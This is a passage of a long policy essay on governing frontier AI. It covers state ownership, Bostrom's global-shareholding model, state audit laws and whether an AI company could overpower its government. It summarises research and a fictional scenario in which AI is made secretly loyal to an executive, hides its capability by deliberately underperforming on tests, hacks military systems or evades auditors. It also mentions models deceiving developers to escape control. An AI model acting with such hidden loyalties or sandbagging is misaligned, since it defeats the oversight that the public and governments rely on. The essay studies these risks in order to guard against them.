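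He also expects the companies to capture their overseers. The economist Alfred Kahn wrote in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry's performance gradually comes to see the public interest as the interest of the existing companies. President Carter later brought Kahn in to fix this problem at the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American airline routes and prices. Kahn concluded that only abolishing the agency would help passengers, and worked with Congress to dismantle it.

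Thierer also worries about foreign competition and free speech. He thinks America leads in technology because private companies could experiment freely, and that it would lose that lead by copying the central control of its authoritarian rivals. He also worries that officials with power over an AI developer could influence the information its models give people. The Trump administration has already used its golden share to keep U.S. Steel from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Thierer also accuses Brendan Carr, who chairs the Federal Communications Commission, of threatening broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war and comedians' remarks about Trump.

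Thierer wants broad taxes and rules that apply to every industry, instead of ownership. He also opposes a ban. R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), which he wrote with Nicholas Thielman, criticizes a September bill as one of the most radical interventions ever proposed in American legislation.

Some of Thierer's evidence fits his target poorly. The Civil Aeronautics Board did not own the airlines and Carr's commission does not own the broadcasters, so these cases count at least as much against powerful regulators, including a strong AI inspectorate, as against public shareholders. *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington* (Huddleston and DeHaven, 2026) has a better example of the trouble with public ownership. After the US Treasury took a controlling stake in the carmaker General Motors during the financial crisis,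 politicians lobbied over which dealerships and factories the company should close. Huddleston and DeHaven want Congress to forbid government stakes in AI companies, to limit how agencies can use contracts, export controls and informal pressure, and to leave safety to transparent but voluntary frameworks.

Competition can prevent any developer from gaining a decisive lead only if the competitors stay close in capability. Swanson argues in *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, DC at Our A.I. Moment* that they have, reporting that two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, nearly match the best American ones at lower cost and that anyone may download them. But this comparison leaves out the stronger models that Anthropic and OpenAI have not released.

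Ordinary law has a similar gap, because it gives a company little reason to disclose what an unreleased model can do. A chief executive who used AI to seize power would still break many laws, and a court could punish the attempt if it failed. Thierer's approach restrains companies' public business much better than their private conduct, so the public would depend on leaks to learn about the latter.

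### Selling shares to the whole world

Nick Bostrom would keep AI development in private hands but spread the ownership much more widely. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes one or more corporations that sell shares to people and governments everywhere and follow rules set by the country where they are based. He thought the industry already roughly resembled this in June 2025, and Anthropic's stock-market listing has since brought it closer.

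In his example, a company based in America issues three classes of share. All three carry equal rights to the profits, but a class A share carries one vote, a class B share ten and a class C share a thousand. Anyone could buy class A shares, but only citizens of countries that had agreed to a framework for responsible AI could buy the other two classes. The company could reserve class C for its founders and other key parties. Foreign governments, including rivals of the United States, could invest up to perhaps 20 per cent per country.

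Bostrom gives these numbers only as an illustration and would like the votes to be widely spread, but such a structure could let people with a small stake control the company. If a company issued only class A and class C shares, the holders of class C would need one share in every thousand to have half the votes. The arrangement that lets founders protect the company's mission would also let them outvote all other shareholders worldwide.

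The host government would keep its usual powers. It could block a dangerous product, halt the development of more advanced models until the company met safety standards, or insist on vetting staff. It would promise not to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares. The promises would ideally be in laws and treaties, and Bostrom suggests ways to make breaking them costly:

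- The company could keep some of its data centres and intellectual property abroad.
- Rich and powerful people in many countries would own shares, so they would have a personal reason to oppose a seizure.
- Foreign governments could hold keys to a remote off switch. With nine countries, for instance, the data centres might run only while at least four of them kept sending a signal, so it would take six to shut them down.

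The company would start under existing corporate law. Once governments were ready to sign international agreements, they could add joint safety standards, arms control or a treaty protecting investors.

Bostrom thinks his model would suit a world in which AGI is only a few years away, mainly because governments could adopt it immediately, while an international agency might take many years or decades to build. A national project would need massive public funding, and an international one would also need a treaty and an untested organisation. His model would use long-established corporate law and property rights, and private investors already have the money. The present developers would probably also prefer it to being taken over.

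But if AI develops very fast, ordinary regulation will also be too slow. Bostrom compares the problem to a military campaign, which generals cannot run by issuing regulations. He would consider regular meetings between the company and a government task force, officials placed inside the company, or even a public-private partnership. Such a partnership would be hard to distinguish from soft nationalisation, a term he uses himself.

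His model therefore supports the third position only in the version with several companies, though Bostrom takes no side on whether there should be one or several. In the single-company version, the government would hold back the company's competitors or let the company buy them, which would remove the rivalry that Thierer relies on. With several companies, competition would limit what any one of them could do, including the good it could do by refusing to sell a harmful product, since another company might sell it instead.

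Bostrom defends the model's fairness by comparing the inequality of world stock ownership with that of a US national project. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to nearly 1, where one person has everything. Americans are about 4.2 per cent of the world's population, so a national project that gave them equal stakes and everyone else nothing would score about 0.96. World stock ownership is slightly less unequal, at roughly 0.90 to 0.92.

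The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that people would hold AI shares in the same pattern as other shares and that every share would carry an equal vote. Bostrom's own class C shares would make votes unequal. Shareholders also have to buy their votes, whereas citizens get theirs free and keep them if they become poor. Most shareholders want the price to rise, so they may not be good at protecting people who own no shares and could be harmed. Bostrom concedes that people in poor countries would have very little influence. He replies that they would have even less over a US government project, and that governments, religious organisations and charities could buy shares for them.

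Shareholders might not learn much about a developer either. Bostrom lists disclosure rules and whistleblower provisions among the reasons developers have preferred to stay private, and mentions that a company could list its shares in the Cayman Islands or Bermuda to minimise what it has to disclose. People around the world could then own shares in AI developers, but they would know less about those companies than if the shares were listed somewhere with stricter disclosure rules.

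The host government could still take control. Bostrom thinks AGI companies would tempt politicians more than arms manufacturers do, because they could make enormous profits, employ few people and be blamed for lost jobs. A government can also exert power over a company without seizing it. Huddleston and DeHaven recount that in June 2026, after the Trump administration abruptly imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic suspended both models for all users. Foreign shareholders could not have prevented that by voting.

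Bostrom's protections against seizure have drawbacks. More data centres in more countries would give spies more places to steal model weights, and no army would want to depend on a system that six foreign governments could turn off. Worse, a company that its own government cannot seize is harder to stop if it becomes the threat. Bostrom sees an advantage in giving both the company and the government real power, since each could then check the other. That works only if the government can still halt the company's research, so the promises to investors in his proposal would have to preserve that power.

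### What current oversight allows

Supporters of outside inspection can cite existing laws and promises as well as proposals. The table compares the main ones by what they let outsiders see and ask, and how they can stop or punish a developer.

| Arrangement | What outsiders see | What they can ask | How they can stop or punish | Models used only inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, enforceable against general-purpose models since August 2026 | Regulators get technical documents; the public gets much less | The European Commission can demand information and test models | Fines, or an order to withdraw a model from the European market | Mostly outside its reach until the company offers the model in Europe |
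| California's law, in force since January 2026 | Published safety plans and reports on released models | Little; officials mainly receive what the law makes companies send | Fines | Companies send the state summaries of the risks |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | Much the same | Fines | Much the same |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027, with audits from 2028 | The same, plus redacted audit summaries | Independent auditors can examine compliance | Fines of up to $3 million per violation | Safety plans, and so the audits, must cover them |
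| Embedded evaluators, pledged in September 2026 | Potentially a great deal, on terms the company accepts | Questions to staff, as far as the company agrees | Publicity | Potentially the best access of all |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | No legal right to see anything | An outside auditor and a board committee can ask questions | No legal penalty | No enforceable duty |

The three state laws are similar enough that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard. They apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, so a company could not avoid them by moving to Texas. California and New York mostly rely on developers to describe their own risks and precautions. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next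 phase of AI regulation* (2026) sees the Illinois law as a shift towards outside verification of those descriptions.

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* explains that the law's heaviest duties fall on companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations and take in more than $500 million a year. Each must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year to check that it has done so. Developers must also report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. These include a model deceiving its developer, outside a controlled test, to escape control in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

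According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, Illinois's emergency agency and attorney general receive the full audit, while the public gets a redacted summary. At least some officials could then see the kind of evidence that Anthropic cut from METR's report.

The audit still has two weaknesses. The company writes the plan and the auditor only checks whether the company followed it, so a modest plan is easier to follow than an ambitious one. The company also chooses and pays the auditor, who may want the work again next year. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports a different complaint from TechNet, an industry association, that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards to guide them. Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the House, replied that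 specialist firms and the large accounting firms could do the job. They may have the staff for it, but TechNet is right that two honest auditors could reach different conclusions, which is a good reason to write common standards but a weak reason to have no audits.

Free-market critics suspect that the largest developers welcome such rules because smaller rivals cannot afford them. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315. Townhall's *GOP Attempts to Slow Pace of AI and Data Center Overreaction* (2026) cites Will Thibeau, formerly of Palantir, who warns that regulation would entrench the two companies as a "duopoly", and Swanson makes a similar charge. The charge doesn't fit the Illinois law well, because the revenue threshold exempts most start-ups from the audits.

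Because the audit threshold is based on revenue, a well-funded laboratory that sold nothing and kept its best model to itself could avoid the audits however powerful the model became. It would still have to report serious incidents, but it would decide for itself when one had occurred. Such a laboratory is close to the secretive project that people fear most, yet it faces lighter regulation than a company with millions of customers. A threshold based on spending or computing power would cover it.

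Fines do little to deter the companies that the law does cover. At the rate Anthropic earned money in the first nine months of 2026, it would earn $3 million in a little over half an hour. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so private citizens cannot sue under it. The EU can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue, which would be about $1 billion based on Anthropic's nine months alone. It can also order a model off the European market. But a company willing to lose its European customers could keep using the model at home, and the laws in the three American states do not let officials halt a training run.

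In practice, the federal government has been the most able to stop a release, as the June export controls showed. Instapundit's *America’s AI Regulation Should Be Rooted in Free Enterprise Principles*, a repost of a piece by the economic commentator James Pethokoukis, cites Thierer's complaint that an informal national-security review can hold up a model with little public explanation. Neither federal nor state oversight is enough for accountability on its own, because federal officials can stop a release without giving their reasons, while the state officials who receive detailed safety reports have no power to stop one.

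### Inspectors inside the companies

Developers increasingly use their best models internally first, and outsiders can't test a dangerous model that never reaches the market. The Illinois law covers internal use, which makes it better than its modest fines suggest. A covered company must review its precautions both before using a model extensively inside the company and before releasing it, and must protect unreleased weights from its own staff as well as outsiders. According to Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), the company must also regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks it has found in its internal use.

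However, these duties mostly concern models that escape control, and do much less to constrain the people who control them. A company could truthfully report every quarter that its strongest model obeyed every instruction. That would be reassuring about accidents, but the model would also obey leaders who were planning to seize power. To detect such a plan, an inspector would need to know who was instructing the model and for what purpose. Many proposed safeguards against coups also start with this information.

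Someone working inside a company would have the best chance of finding out whether it follows its safety practices. In September Amodei proposed that every frontier developer take in outside evaluators to verify this. Anthropic committed to doing so, and OpenAI said it would do the same. An embedded evaluator could question researchers the day after a strange result, without waiting for the annual audit. An evaluator who worked at several developers could also compare them, and notice that a precaution one company called impossible was routine at another. Evaluators could not make such comparisons if a single national project were the only developer.

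Bostrom notes that the American government already places employees in defence contractors' plants to monitor production, quality and compliance, although it usually owns no part of the business. These employees have influence because they represent the main customer, who can refuse to pay. An evaluator invited by a developer, as METR was by Anthropic, has no similar power. Congress could strengthen such evaluators' position by giving them a legal right of access, barring the company from dismissing them, and requiring a regulator to act on their warnings within days.

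The White House Accord is more limited. The Associated Press reported that Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed it on 29 September, and that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These measures could improve a well-meaning company's practices. But the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so it would not restrain a company that had decided to break it.

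Even the binding measures may take effect late. Wilson Sonsini says most of the Illinois law takes effect in January 2027, but safety plans and audits don't become compulsory until a year later. If AI-driven research brings the rapid advances that OpenAI's chief scientist thinks possible in 2027, the first auditors may be checking plans written for much weaker models.

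## Whether a company could overpower a state

The three positions disagree first on whether an AI developer could grow stronger than its own government. If none could, a late audit would be little more than a nuisance, and there would be much less reason to want the state in charge of AI, since a company has no army and the police can walk into its offices. Anyone who thinks a developer could overpower its government has to explain how a business with a few thousand employees would defeat a country with more than a million soldiers.

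### Why seizing power takes many people

Rulers depend on soldiers, police officers and civil servants to carry out their orders, and on taxes on other people's labour to fund the state. In *These Parchment Barriers*, Dean Ball cites the philosopher David Hume's remark that political leaders have nothing to support them but opinion. Ball, who leads a team at OpenAI but was writing in a personal capacity, fears that this will stop being true once machines can enforce orders and data centres can supply the revenue.

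People who plot against a ruler also need help. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could assist coups, explains how they get it in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. He relies on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers dread fighting one another and want to be on the winning side, so each does what he expects the others to do. Plotters capture a radio station, announce that the generals support them, and hope that nobody contradicts them. Some call the senior commanders to a meeting, tell them that everyone present has agreed to the coup, and wait to see whether anyone objects.

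A tenth of an army can bring down a government in this way even if the rest would have preferred to keep it. But that tenth is still thousands of people, any of whom could refuse to take part or reveal the plan, and governing afterwards takes many more. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became so widely unpopular that it handed back power.

Companies have seldom tried to overpower a state. An American fruit company once arranged a coup in a poor country, the usual example of a "banana republic". Yevgeny Prigozhin, who ran a Russian mercenary company, marched towards Moscow and then gave up. Davidson knows of no arms manufacturer that has used its own weapons to seize power. A manufacturer would need trained soldiers to operate the weapons and several rival suppliers to join the plot. Both obstacles could disappear if weapons operated themselves and one developer's AI designed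 most of them.

### How AI could replace the accomplices

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this possibility in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking, and that can also control robots. No such system existed when they wrote. They estimate that by 2030 a developer could run millions or even billions of copies, each of which might do a month's or a year's thinking in a day. They name three risk factors.

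An AI workforce could be loyal to one leader, who would no longer have to persuade employees who might refuse or report an illegal order. He could eventually replace his closest allies with AI too, so even the people who helped him gain power would have no leverage over him.

AI systems could also have secret loyalties, appearing to serve the organisation that uses them while really serving somebody else. The danger is greatest when AI does most of the work of building new AI, because one generation could pass the loyalty on to the next and few people would be watching. Researchers have already built simple models that conceal an aim until they can act on it. Forethought adds that the deception in existing models is crude and easy to discover, and that detection will improve.

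Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to the strongest AI. By April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and rising costs may further reduce the number of leading developers. Within a company, researchers currently need the best models for their work, but if AI did the research, the company could restrict those models to its senior executives.

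Each factor makes the others worse. An executive with exclusive access to the best AI researchers could have them give a model a secret loyalty that no outsider is skilled enough to find. That model could then deliberately perform badly on tests so that nobody else knew how capable it was.

### Routes open to a company

The coup report describes four ways of seizing power with military AI. One, a chain of command in which every machine obeys a single official, mainly suits heads of government. A company could use the other three.

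The developer could supply the armed forces with AI that is secretly loyal to it. Davidson thinks that if a tenth of the military's AI systems obeyed the developer and the rest did nothing during the crisis, the developer could win, just as a tenth of a human army could. A developer with a large advantage in hacking could instead break into the military's autonomous weapons, disabling some and taking over others. Both routes work only if the state has already automated many of its weapons.

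A company could build its own force quickly and in secret, because AI would design the weapons and robots would make them. In one of Forethought's illustrations, a company automates its research, replaces its staff, raises trillions of dollars and builds factories full of general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to make thousands of tiny drones, which attack the country's leaders. The company might not have broken any law before that order. But factories on that scale are easy to see, so the plan relies on officials tolerating them until it is too late.

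In the interview, Davidson points out further difficulties for a company. A president can openly demand that military AI obey him and claim that the law supports this, whereas a company has to keep the AI's loyalty to it secret for years. Somebody might discover that loyalty by testing an old copy of the model with a better method. The army would also use hundreds of specialised systems rather than one chatbot, and people looking for Chinese sabotage would inspect many of them. He thinks a very advanced AI could probably find a workable plan, but that for most of the period of rapid progress, AI might advise the plotters that they would get caught.

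### A chief executive who takes over quietly

In *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (2025), Alex Kastner imagines a company that takes over without armed force. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario whose timetable Kastner borrows for concreteness.

In a fictional scenario set in July 2027, a company called OpenBrain has hundreds of thousands of AI programmers that are better than any human. Its chief executive wants to cure diseases and fix the climate, and he also likes being in control. He expects the government to panic and push him aside. He has private access to a model that refuses nothing and keeps no record, and in August he orders it to make the company's future models secretly loyal to him. A few submissive employees help him without knowing why.

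The president then sets up an oversight committee, and the chief executive loses his special privileges. But the next model already serves him. It frightens ambitious committee members out of plotting themselves, and in 2028 it helps persuade the government to hand over rival developers' computing power on the grounds of competing with China. The rivals demand an audit, which finds nothing because their tools are weaker than the model they are testing. By late 2028 the AI runs much of the economy and most social media, where it quietly favours him. A friend of his wins the presidency. The chief executive could stage a military coup but doesn't need to, because presidents and congressmen now defer to him.

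Kastner makes four assumptions. The first is that developers can give AI the goals they intend. The second is that checking an AI's goals is harder, so nobody discovers the plot. The third is that one company in one country has a commanding lead. The fourth is that its chief executive is power-hungry and takes the opportunity, and Kastner leaves readers to judge how plausible that is. He admits that the first two are in tension, because someone who cannot check an AI's goals will struggle to know that he has set them correctly, and he thinks the first may well be false.

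This tension might deter a real plotter, because until the end a loyal AI looks the same as one that is only using him. Davidson's interviewer, Daniel Filan, made the similar point that an executive with a comfortable life would be foolish to accept even a 5 per cent chance that his secretly loyal AI had plans of its own. Davidson was only partly persuaded. He replied that the company might have much better tests than outsiders do, and that executives willing to sell the AI to everyone had already accepted most of the risk. But he conceded that a plotter would have to spread the AI into the armed forces faster than rivals did, and that executives who feared losing control of it would hesitate to do that.

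### Whether quiet influence would be enough

Some readers of Kastner's post doubted that its methods would work. One guessed that slightly biased media and subtle sabotage of opponents could multiply a chief executive's odds of becoming dictator by at most about ten. If his odds started at 1 to 1,000, that would raise them to 1 to 100. The same reader compared the AI's influence to TikTok's and doubted that the app could ever have put a much more pro-Chinese candidate in power, because the losing side would notice that something was wrong. Another reader accepted that AI could nudge large groups but saw no evidence that it could make particular people do particular things.

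Kastner and others answered that the chief executive would have millions of copies of the AI, rather than a single adviser. The copies would know what every important person wanted and could coordinate their influence, and the chief executive would start with wealth and prestige. When somebody pointed out that *AI 2027* describes the AI as "wildly superhuman" at politics, the first sceptic agreed that such an AI would probably succeed, though his doubt still applies to weaker systems.

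There is little evidence about AI's political skill. Davidson recalled an experiment by University of Zurich researchers in which AI posing as people on a debating forum was remarkably persuasive, but the researchers had broken the forum's rules and did not expect to publish it. He expects AI to master strategy later than persuasion, because models learn persuasion from countless recorded arguments, while it may take years to find out whether a political plan worked. The scenario requires AI to be so much better at both than politicians, journalists and rival AI systems that none of them can organise a defence.

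### The state's advantages

The strongest reason to doubt that a company could overpower a state is that the company's own government starts with far more force, can watch what it does, and can take it over or threaten to. For this reason, *AGI and World Government* (2026), an unfinished research note also published by Forethought, ranks a private company as the least likely kind of project to become a world government in practice. The note argues that the first project to build AGI might do so if AI then improved very quickly. Such a project could automate nearly the whole economy, raise its own army and disarm everybody else, "unless quickly checked by other actors".

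This argument is strong at present. A company that attacked its government today would lose within hours. Human soldiers still make up the armed forces, human researchers still run the developers, and officials could cut off the electricity to data centres, which cannot be hidden or moved out of reach.

The argument holds only if officials notice the danger in time. They can see new buildings and orders for chips, but the important change may happen inside an unreleased model. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, and a government that saw only a company's public products would probably learn of a danger even later.

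Officials might also struggle to tell a company preparing to seize power from one succeeding in business, since both would buy chips, build robots and keep their best models private. The government might need AI to analyse the evidence, and the best AI for the job might belong to the company under investigation. Cotra (2026) warns in *Could a company overpower nations?* that people could end up relying on Claude for protection against Claude itself.

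The government must then act. The export controls of June 2026, which led Anthropic to suspend two models, show that the US government can move abruptly against a leading developer. But that required little sacrifice from the government. Shutting down a company that ran the army's logistics would be much harder, especially during a race with China and over a suspicion that nobody could prove. In Kastner's fictional scenario, the government intervenes a few months too late, and its superior force doesn't help because the models of the company it seizes obey someone else.

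Forethought's note predicts that the government would step in if a private company developed advanced AI first. A reader replied to Cotra that partial or full nationalisation was much more likely than a corporate takeover. Both may be right about most cases, but the danger lies in those where AI improves faster than government agencies can decide how to respond.

### Whether rivals would keep up

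A company can dominate only if others lack similar AI to resist it. One possible outcome listed in Forethought's note is that competitors soon catch up and not much happens. Experience so far supports this. Cotra wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had stayed within a few months of one another for about two years. Staff move between them, and each can study the others' products.

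She fears that the same lead of a few months could come to matter much more. Suppose one company is three months ahead of another. METR estimates that research at Anthropic moves at roughly twice its old speed, which would make a three-month lead equal to about six months of progress at the old rate. If AI made research ten times as fast, the lead would equal two and a half years of progress. The follower would also be speeding up, but it would face a much stronger opponent for those three months, and a leader willing to sabotage its rivals could use the time to do so.

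Davidson thinks even one close competitor could provide much of the protection, because the two developers could examine each other's models for hidden loyalties. The army could let one company's AI control a robot and let the other's switch the robot off. A plot would then work only if both systems were secretly loyal to the plotter.

However, governments cannot easily keep companies' AI capabilities similar, and Cotra notes that a close race leaves developers less time for safety. She suggests requiring companies to sell outsiders any model that they use themselves, and to train their models to obey the law instead of the company. A third party would check that they do both. Requiring companies to sell their models would end their exclusive access, but it would also give criminals and foreign states a chance to buy the most dangerous systems.

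### Safeguards against a coup

To deal with that problem, Forethought proposes giving different people access to different AI abilities. The public would be able to use AI for general strategy wherever possible, people who defend critical systems would get hacking tools first, and several government bodies would supervise weapons research. Anthropic did something similar with Claude Mythos in 2026, when it let some organisations use the model to find and repair weaknesses in important software. This strengthened the defenders, but Anthropic chose which organisations got access.

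The report also proposes rules and ways to enforce them. AI should follow the law and refuse to help anyone build AI with secret loyalties. The armed forces should buy AI from several independent developers, and no one person should command enough machines to stage a coup. Inside a company, different teams should control different stages of development, more than one person should review the code, and security should protect against the chief executive as well as spies. Independent auditors should have full access to the models and their training data to look for secret loyalties. Another team should try to get past all these defences under realistic conditions.

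Telling AI to obey the law is hard because the two sides in a constitutional crisis disagree about what the law is. Filan joked that he was only 90 per cent sure the US Air Force was constitutional, because the Constitution mentions an army and a navy but no air force. An AI that always deferred to an official committee would let that committee stage a coup. The authors instead want developers to test models on an enormous number of awkward cases.

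A leader who wanted power could try to remove the safeguards first. The authors answer that he could not change a contract with the government alone, and that employees would ask questions if he abolished a security measure that took them almost no time. They also think many potential usurpers are opportunists, who would take power if it came easily but would not spend years dismantling precautions. That seems a reasonable assumption about most executives, but it offers little protection against a determined one. The AI Futures Project is more optimistic about the state's ability to prevent a takeover. It thinks a sufficiently worried government could stop insiders from making AI loyal to themselves, and that this would be considerably easier than stopping AI from developing harmful goals of its own.

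### Guesses at the probability

Assuming AI itself does not take over, members of the AI Futures team put the chance of a chief executive using AI to become dictator at between 2 and 20 per cent. They do not assume the rest of Kastner's story, and their guesses would be higher if they included small groups.

*Paths to extreme power concentration*, a November post by the pseudonymous nonplus (2026), estimates a chance of about 8 per cent that fewer than 25 people come to control the future through routes that involve only an AI company's leader, if superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. The estimate for all routes is about 23 per cent, and most of the difference comes from heads of government. The company's share is small because a company has to get past its own government, as Forethought's note explains.

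Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States, by either a company or the executive branch, at 10 per cent, and called the number "very made up". He reasoned that two necessary steps, such as an executive deciding to do something outrageous and the plan then working, might each have about a 40 per cent chance, which gives a 16 per cent chance that both happen. He then wondered whether his estimate should be higher, since the chances of a company coup and an executive coup might have to be added together.

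These people have thought about the subject for longer than almost anyone, but they share many assumptions and none of them has a record of past cases to check against. A simple calculation shows more clearly what a reader has to believe. The figures below are invented, and each is conditional on the steps before it:

- one company gains a large lead: 0.2;
- its leader tries to seize power: 0.1;
- nobody who could stop the attempt notices in time: 0.2;
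- the attempt succeeds: 0.3.

Multiplying the four figures gives 0.12 per cent, or about 1 chance in 830. The table changes one figure at a time. The low and high figures are also invented.

| Step | Starting figure | With a low figure | With a high figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large lead | 0.2 | 0.05 gives 0.03% | 0.6 gives 0.36% |
| Leader tries | 0.1 | 0.01 gives 0.012% | 0.5 gives 0.6% |
| Goes unnoticed | 0.2 | 0.05 gives 0.03% | 0.8 gives 0.48% |
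| Succeeds | 0.3 | 0.1 gives 0.04% | 0.8 gives 0.32% |

Doubling any step's probability doubles the result, so the most uncertain step matters most. Here that is the leader's intention, where going from the low figure to the high one multiplies the result by fifty. Probabilities of 0.4, 0.25, 0.4 and 0.5 give 2 per cent, the bottom of the AI Futures range. Reaching 20 per cent takes something like 0.8, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.6, with every step more likely than not.

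The steps would change together, because a very large lead would make a plot easier both to hide and to carry out. If the lead raised the last two figures to 0.6 and 0.7, the answer would be 0.84 per cent, seven times as high, with no change in the leader's character. The calculation also counts every attempt that officials notice as a failure. If one noticed attempt in 20 succeeded anyway, because officials hesitated or were already too weak to stop it, the total would rise from 0.12 to 0.2 per cent.

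The size of a company's lead is the easiest step to observe. If outsiders regularly tested unreleased models, they could see whether the leading companies were still close and how fast any of them was pulling ahead. The lead would grow if companies merged or if one company got most of the available computing power.

Outsiders will always have poor evidence of a chief executive's intentions, but they can learn a little from his conduct. They should worry more if he weakens his board, demands a private model without safeguards or turns inspectors away, and somewhat less if he accepts limits that he could not later remove.

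Controlled trials could test whether a plot would go unnoticed. One team would give models harmless secret loyalties, and independent auditors would try to find them. The third figure should fall if the auditors reliably succeeded and rise if they kept failing. It should also rise if companies replaced most of the researchers who might notice a plot and report it.

A company's chance of overpowering a state depends on how many weapons can act without soldiers, how many developers supply the AI in them, and how much robots can manufacture without human help. It also depends on how quickly the state can respond, which a government could measure by timing a rehearsed shutdown of one company's data centres.

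## Whether governments are able to run frontier AI development

Shutting down an AI company's data centres takes much less skill than doing the company's work. A national AI project would need money, computing power, expert staff, quick decisions, protection from spies, and people able to judge whether a model is safe. A government can have plenty of some of these and very little of others, but critics of government-led development tend to treat competence as one thing that a state either has or lacks.

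### Money

Government-led AI development is usually compared with the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, estimate that each cost about 0.4 per cent of American economic output a year, or $100 billion in today's economy. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, give the same share for the Manhattan Project at its peak, but 0.8 per cent, or about $244 billion, for NASA at its peak during Apollo. The NASA figure is probably higher because it covers all of the agency's work, not just Apollo, in its most expensive period.

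Private companies now spend more than that. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports the four companies' planned investment for that year. The total is about seven times Chessen and Martell's figure and three times the figure for NASA, but it isn't directly comparable because it measures capital spending, which goes on long-lasting assets such as buildings and machines. It includes Amazon's warehouses, ordinary cloud services and data centres abroad, and leaves out most researchers' pay. The companies also expect to earn the money back from customers.

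The historical figures include wages and running costs, and the Manhattan Project was not meant to make a profit. The figures also look large partly because they are expressed as shares of the whole economy. Adjusted only for inflation, the entire project cost between $30 billion and $40 billion, less than any of the four companies planned to invest in 2026 alone.

The American government could afford a project the size of Apollo, which would add 3 or 4 per cent to federal spending. Congress would have to approve the money, which it does more readily during a war or a pandemic than before one. Most other governments could not keep up. If Britain spent the same share of its output, 0.8 per cent, that would be only about $30 billion a year.

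### Computing power

In July 2025, Berg and Ho of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated that a national project could manage a training run of about 2 × 10^29 arithmetic operations by the end of 2027. They assumed that the government would pool private computing power and spend as much, relative to the economy, as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme did at its peak. Such a run would use roughly 10,000 times as many operations as GPT-4 needed, and 500 times as many as the largest run as of July 2025.

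Berg and Ho estimated this figure in two ways. First, they assumed that the government spends $244 billion a year for three years, four-fifths of it on hardware. One dollar's worth of Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 22 billion operations a second, and they assumed that this improves by 30 per cent a year. They also assumed a 100-day run with the chips working at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, and doubled the result because less precise arithmetic is faster. The total is about 1.2 × 10^29 operations. Second, they extended the trend in Nvidia's sales and assumed that the project took over most of America's AI chips, which gave it the equivalent of 27 million H100s and about 3 × 10^29 operations.

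Berg and Ho think a determined government could supply enough electricity for the chips, which would need 7.4 gigawatts in one place, more than New York City uses on average. Epoch had earlier found that power plants above 3 gigawatts take around five years to build. But the industry already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and officials could use the Defense Production Act to give the project priority.

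Berg and Ho assume ample money and political support. They acknowledge two other limits on their estimate. A war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips, and researchers need time for smaller trial runs before they can trust a huge one. The 2027 date no longer looks achievable for a government project, since the first calculation requires three years of spending and Congress has not begun funding one.

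The companies have raised their own spending far above the government spending that Berg and Ho assumed. Extra federal money would therefore matter less than the authority to make rivals pool their chips. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling alone would give the largest project four or five times as much computing power and bring its progress forward by about a year. No company can order its competitors to hand over their chips, so this authority is the clearest advantage a government would bring.

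China may be better at the construction. Chessen and Martell say it plans to build 150 new nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035 and is adding electricity generation five times as fast as the United States. American export controls limit its access to the best chips, though it can partly compensate by using more of the older ones.

### Who built the bomb and the Moon rocket

A government could lead AI development without having civil servants write the code, much as the US government led the Manhattan Project while companies did most of the building and manufacturing. The Army Corps of Engineers ran the project under General Leslie Groves, who chose the sites, signed the contracts and controlled security. DuPont designed, built and operated the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, a subsidiary of Eastman Kodak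 ran one uranium plant and Union Carbide ran another. Even Los Alamos, where physicists designed the bomb, operated under a contract with the University of California.

Apollo relied on contractors too. Grumman built the lunar module, North American Aviation built the command module, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology designed the guidance computer.

A government can therefore lead a project without building much itself, so the objection that the state can't build AI is a weak one. A better objection is that the government knew more about what it was buying during the Manhattan Project and Apollo than it does with AI today. In 1942 no company had an atomic bomb business or a secret method of making plutonium. The government brought the leading physicists into the project, and it owned the plants and everything they produced. NASA employed thousands of engineers who could argue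 with Grumman about a design.

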